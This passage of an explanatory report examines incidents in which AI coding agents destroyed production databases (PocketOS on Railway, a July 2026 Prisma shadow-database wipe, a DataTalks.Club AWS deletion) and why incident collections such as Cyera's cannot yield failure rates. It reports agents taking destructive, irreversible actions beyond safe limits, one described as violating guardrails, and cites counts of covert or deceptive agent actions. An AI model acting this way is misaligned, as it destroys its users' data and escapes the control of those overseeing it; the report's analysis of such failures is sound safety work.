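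Railway later recovered the database with all its data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate copies for disasters, and the agent's request had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The incident therefore caused an outage and emergency work but did not permanently destroy three months of records. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions and now also delays the deletion of backups.

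### The July 2026 database wipe

A developer reported on Reddit in late July that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a website's entire database within ten minutes. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, whose title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent ran in Claude Code with direct access to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

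It used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma rebuild that structure in a disposable "shadow" database:

1. The user supplies the address of the shadow database.
2. Prisma erases everything in it.
3. Prisma replays the project's saved changes, one after another, to work out what the real database should look like.

The agent entered the address of the production database in step 1. Prisma then emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of saved changes. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, were missing afterwards because the old set didn't include them. The site lost its users and reviews, nearly 130 records of software tools, and other content.

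It isn't clear whether the model mistook the production database for a test one or didn't know that Prisma would erase whatever database it was given. The agent acted through a command line, using database credentials that allowed it to delete everything. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The site was a personal project, so the damage was much smaller than at PocketOS.

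In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the tools more than the agents. Madden writes for Prisma and is promoting a new version that needs no shadow database, but the criticism of the old design is fair. Prisma erased the shadow database on every run without asking, and the only protection against this mistake was a warning in the documentation. An earlier update had made Prisma block its most destructive commands when it detected an agent. That didn't prevent this wipe, perhaps because the erasure happened inside "migrate diff", whose name suggests a harmless comparison.

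Human approval might not have helped much for the same reason. A reviewer would have had to notice that one address in the command belonged to the live database.

In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway support thread, a customer who had deleted data inside a working database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway had a snapshot of it. An undo window for volumes wouldn't have helped this customer either, because the database still existed.

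The July case is less well documented than the PocketOS one because it rests mainly on an anonymous developer's post. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of it, but two are later write-ups, and one of those dates the event to early August, although Antipov had already described it on 30 July.

### A deletion on AWS

Chandler (2026) describes a third case in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, used Claude Code to build a new website on AWS infrastructure that DataTalks.Club's course platform also used. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake. While trying to remove them, it deleted the production database.

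The agent worked through Terraform, so this was another command-line case. Chandler doesn't say which credential it used. Grigorev had let the agent handle both Terraform's plan and the deletion, which removed the last human check. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a higher level of support. He then turned on deletion protection, added backups and began daily tests to check that they could be restored.

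### No confirmed case of damage by clicking

*Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by the security company Zenity Labs, describes how an agent in a logged-in browser could, among other things, stop all of a user's virtual servers on AWS. The warning is plausible, but the analysis does not report this as an actual incident.

*What broke when an AI agent drove real websites overnight* (tthanh2k6, 2026) is the closest first-hand account of a browser agent. On 16 November, tthanh2k6 left Claude Code connected to a personal Chrome browser through a browser tool they had built. The agent read news sites, filled in forms, set up a Reddit profile and booked a call.

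On a test form, the tool reported that it had entered a date, but the date picker cleared the field when the agent moved on, and the form was submitted without the date. The author fixed this by making the tool read the value back and retype it if it had changed. When a second Claude session used the same browser, the tool mixed up the two connections and one hung for more than 100 seconds. These faults could easily occur on a cloud console, but none of the sites was one, and the author reports no damage.

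The lack of a confirmed console incident isn't strong evidence that browser agents are safe. Companies may rarely give them access to production, while coding agents with command-line access are common. People may also mistake an agent's wrong click for the engineer's own, since the provider's log records the change under the engineer's name.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

The security company Cyera published a much larger collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), in May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to remove irrelevant records and sort the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

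Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. That doesn't make the cases false, but there are other reasons not to treat 188 as a count of cloud accidents:

- The collection covers a wide range of systems. It includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic, trading agents that lost money, and a customer-service system whose records were publicly accessible.
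- Some cases rest on a single user's complaint. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had created a new Google Cloud project without permission, though the exact trigger was unclear.
- The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so.
- They give no error rate for the sorting and no precise rule for what counted as confirmed.

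Halamish and Tokarev's PocketOS entry also wrongly states that some of the data was permanently lost, although Railway had reported a full recovery a month earlier. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public tracker entry with an AI-generated summary, likewise lists "significant data loss". Such collections are useful for finding cases, but the details need checking against the accounts of the people involved.

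The most relevant group is 65 incidents of deletion and code destruction, which Halamish and Tokarev attribute overwhelmingly to coding agents. This fits the three cases above and suggests that the collection contains little about agents that click through a browser interface.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs. Incident reports alone can't establish this rate because they cover only some of the harmful runs and don't give the total number of runs.

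If only one in ten such incidents becomes public, the 65 reported deletions would imply a true total of 650. If agents had made a million runs with access that allowed a deletion, about one run in 1,500 would have ended in one. If they had made a billion, the rate would be about one run in 1.5 million. The number of runs and the share of incidents that become public are hypothetical, and the incident reports can't show which figures are closer to the truth.

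A rise in incidents is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December, which they link to wider use of coding agents. That is probably right, but wider use also means more runs without incidents. If use grew tenfold and incidents fivefold, the risk per run would have halved. Greater press interest could also have increased the share of incidents reported.

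The count also depends on how an incident is defined. Chandler cites a separate collection by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026. The Centre counted covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, whether or not they harmed a company.

The reports also don't give a fair picture of which failures are most common. A deleted database is obvious and newsworthy, while a firewall port left open may go unnoticed for months. Halamish and Tokarev themselves expect that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions.

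### Records that could supply a rate

Several kinds of record could fill the gaps, though none would be enough alone.

| Record | What it would count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's audit log, with agent sessions marked | All agent sessions and the changes made in them | Whether the customer wanted each change |
| Logs from the agent's own software | All runs of that agent, including uneventful ones | Other agents, and harm discovered later |
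| Deletions that customers undo | Deletions that someone noticed and reversed | Other kinds of damage |
| Mandatory incident reports | Harmful cases above a set threshold | Uneventful runs |

Anthropic already lets business customers send records of activity in its Cowork product to their own monitoring systems, so a company could count its agent's runs. Alibaba Cloud counted the procedures its console agent checked, so it could publish a completion rate, but it gave no figure for unwanted changes.

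If cloud providers marked agent sessions in their logs, sessions without incidents would help estimate how often agents cause harm. For example, if a thorough review of 10,000 agent sessions in the console found no harmful changes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions would be about 0.03%, assuming the sessions were independent. To compare clicking through the console with running commands, the provider would also have to record which interface the agent used and match sessions by task and permissions. Otherwise the console might look safer because companies used it mainly for reading dashboards.

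A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the bias towards dramatic stories, especially if it covered harm that a company had repaired without disclosing it. But a regulator would still need the number of agent sessions from the providers to calculate an incident rate.
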